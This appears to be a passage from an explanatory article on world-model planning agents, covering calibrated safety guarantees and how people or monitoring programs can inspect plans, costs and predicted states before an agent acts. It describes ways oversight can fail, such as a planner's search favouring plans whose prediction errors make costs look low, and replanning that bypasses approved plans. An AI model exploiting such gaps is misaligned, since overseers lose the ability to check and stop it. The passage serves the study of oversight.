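| Limit on errors | Known in advance | Measured on recordings | Measured on recordings |
| Unsafe states | Written by engineers | Learned classifier | Learned obstacle map and written rules |
| Guarantee | Holds for every error within the limit | Holds with a chosen probability | Holds with a chosen probability at the end of each block of actions |

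These guarantees assume that the plan the agent executes resembles the calibration data, but a planner's search makes this less likely. If 10% of plans have errors outside their tubes, a search over 1,000 candidates includes about 100 such plans, and their predicted costs may be low because of those errors. Kim and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover all the candidates at once, and that applying it to the chosen plan requires a further assumption. The guarantee also covers only plans executed without replanning, among obstacles that don't move.

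### Reading a plan before the agent acts

The design lets an overseer, either a person or a monitoring program, inspect a plan before the agent acts. The computer holds a list of intended actions, a predicted state for each step and a cost for each state. Because the cost is a sum of separate terms, the overseer can see which one made the plan attractive and whether any guardrail came close to its limit, and can veto the plan. After the action, the overseer can compare the predicted state with the observed one and stop the agent if the gap is unusually large.

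The predicted states are harder to read than the costs because they are lists of unlabelled numbers, and someone has to train a probe to turn them into positions or angles. Kim and colleagues needed recordings labelled with the vehicle's true state to train theirs. They also warn that a probe's output combines its own errors with those of the prediction. Some quantities may be hard to recover, as the cube's orientation was in LeWorldModel. The critic is even harder to interpret, because it summarises everything beyond the horizon in one number.

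An agent may not follow an approved plan past the first action, because replanning can replace the rest. A person can review each new plan if the planner is as slow as V-JEPA 2-AC, but when the agent makes many decisions a second, only another program can keep up. Unless that program has its own sensors or model, it has to rely on the same predictions that the planner may be exploiting.
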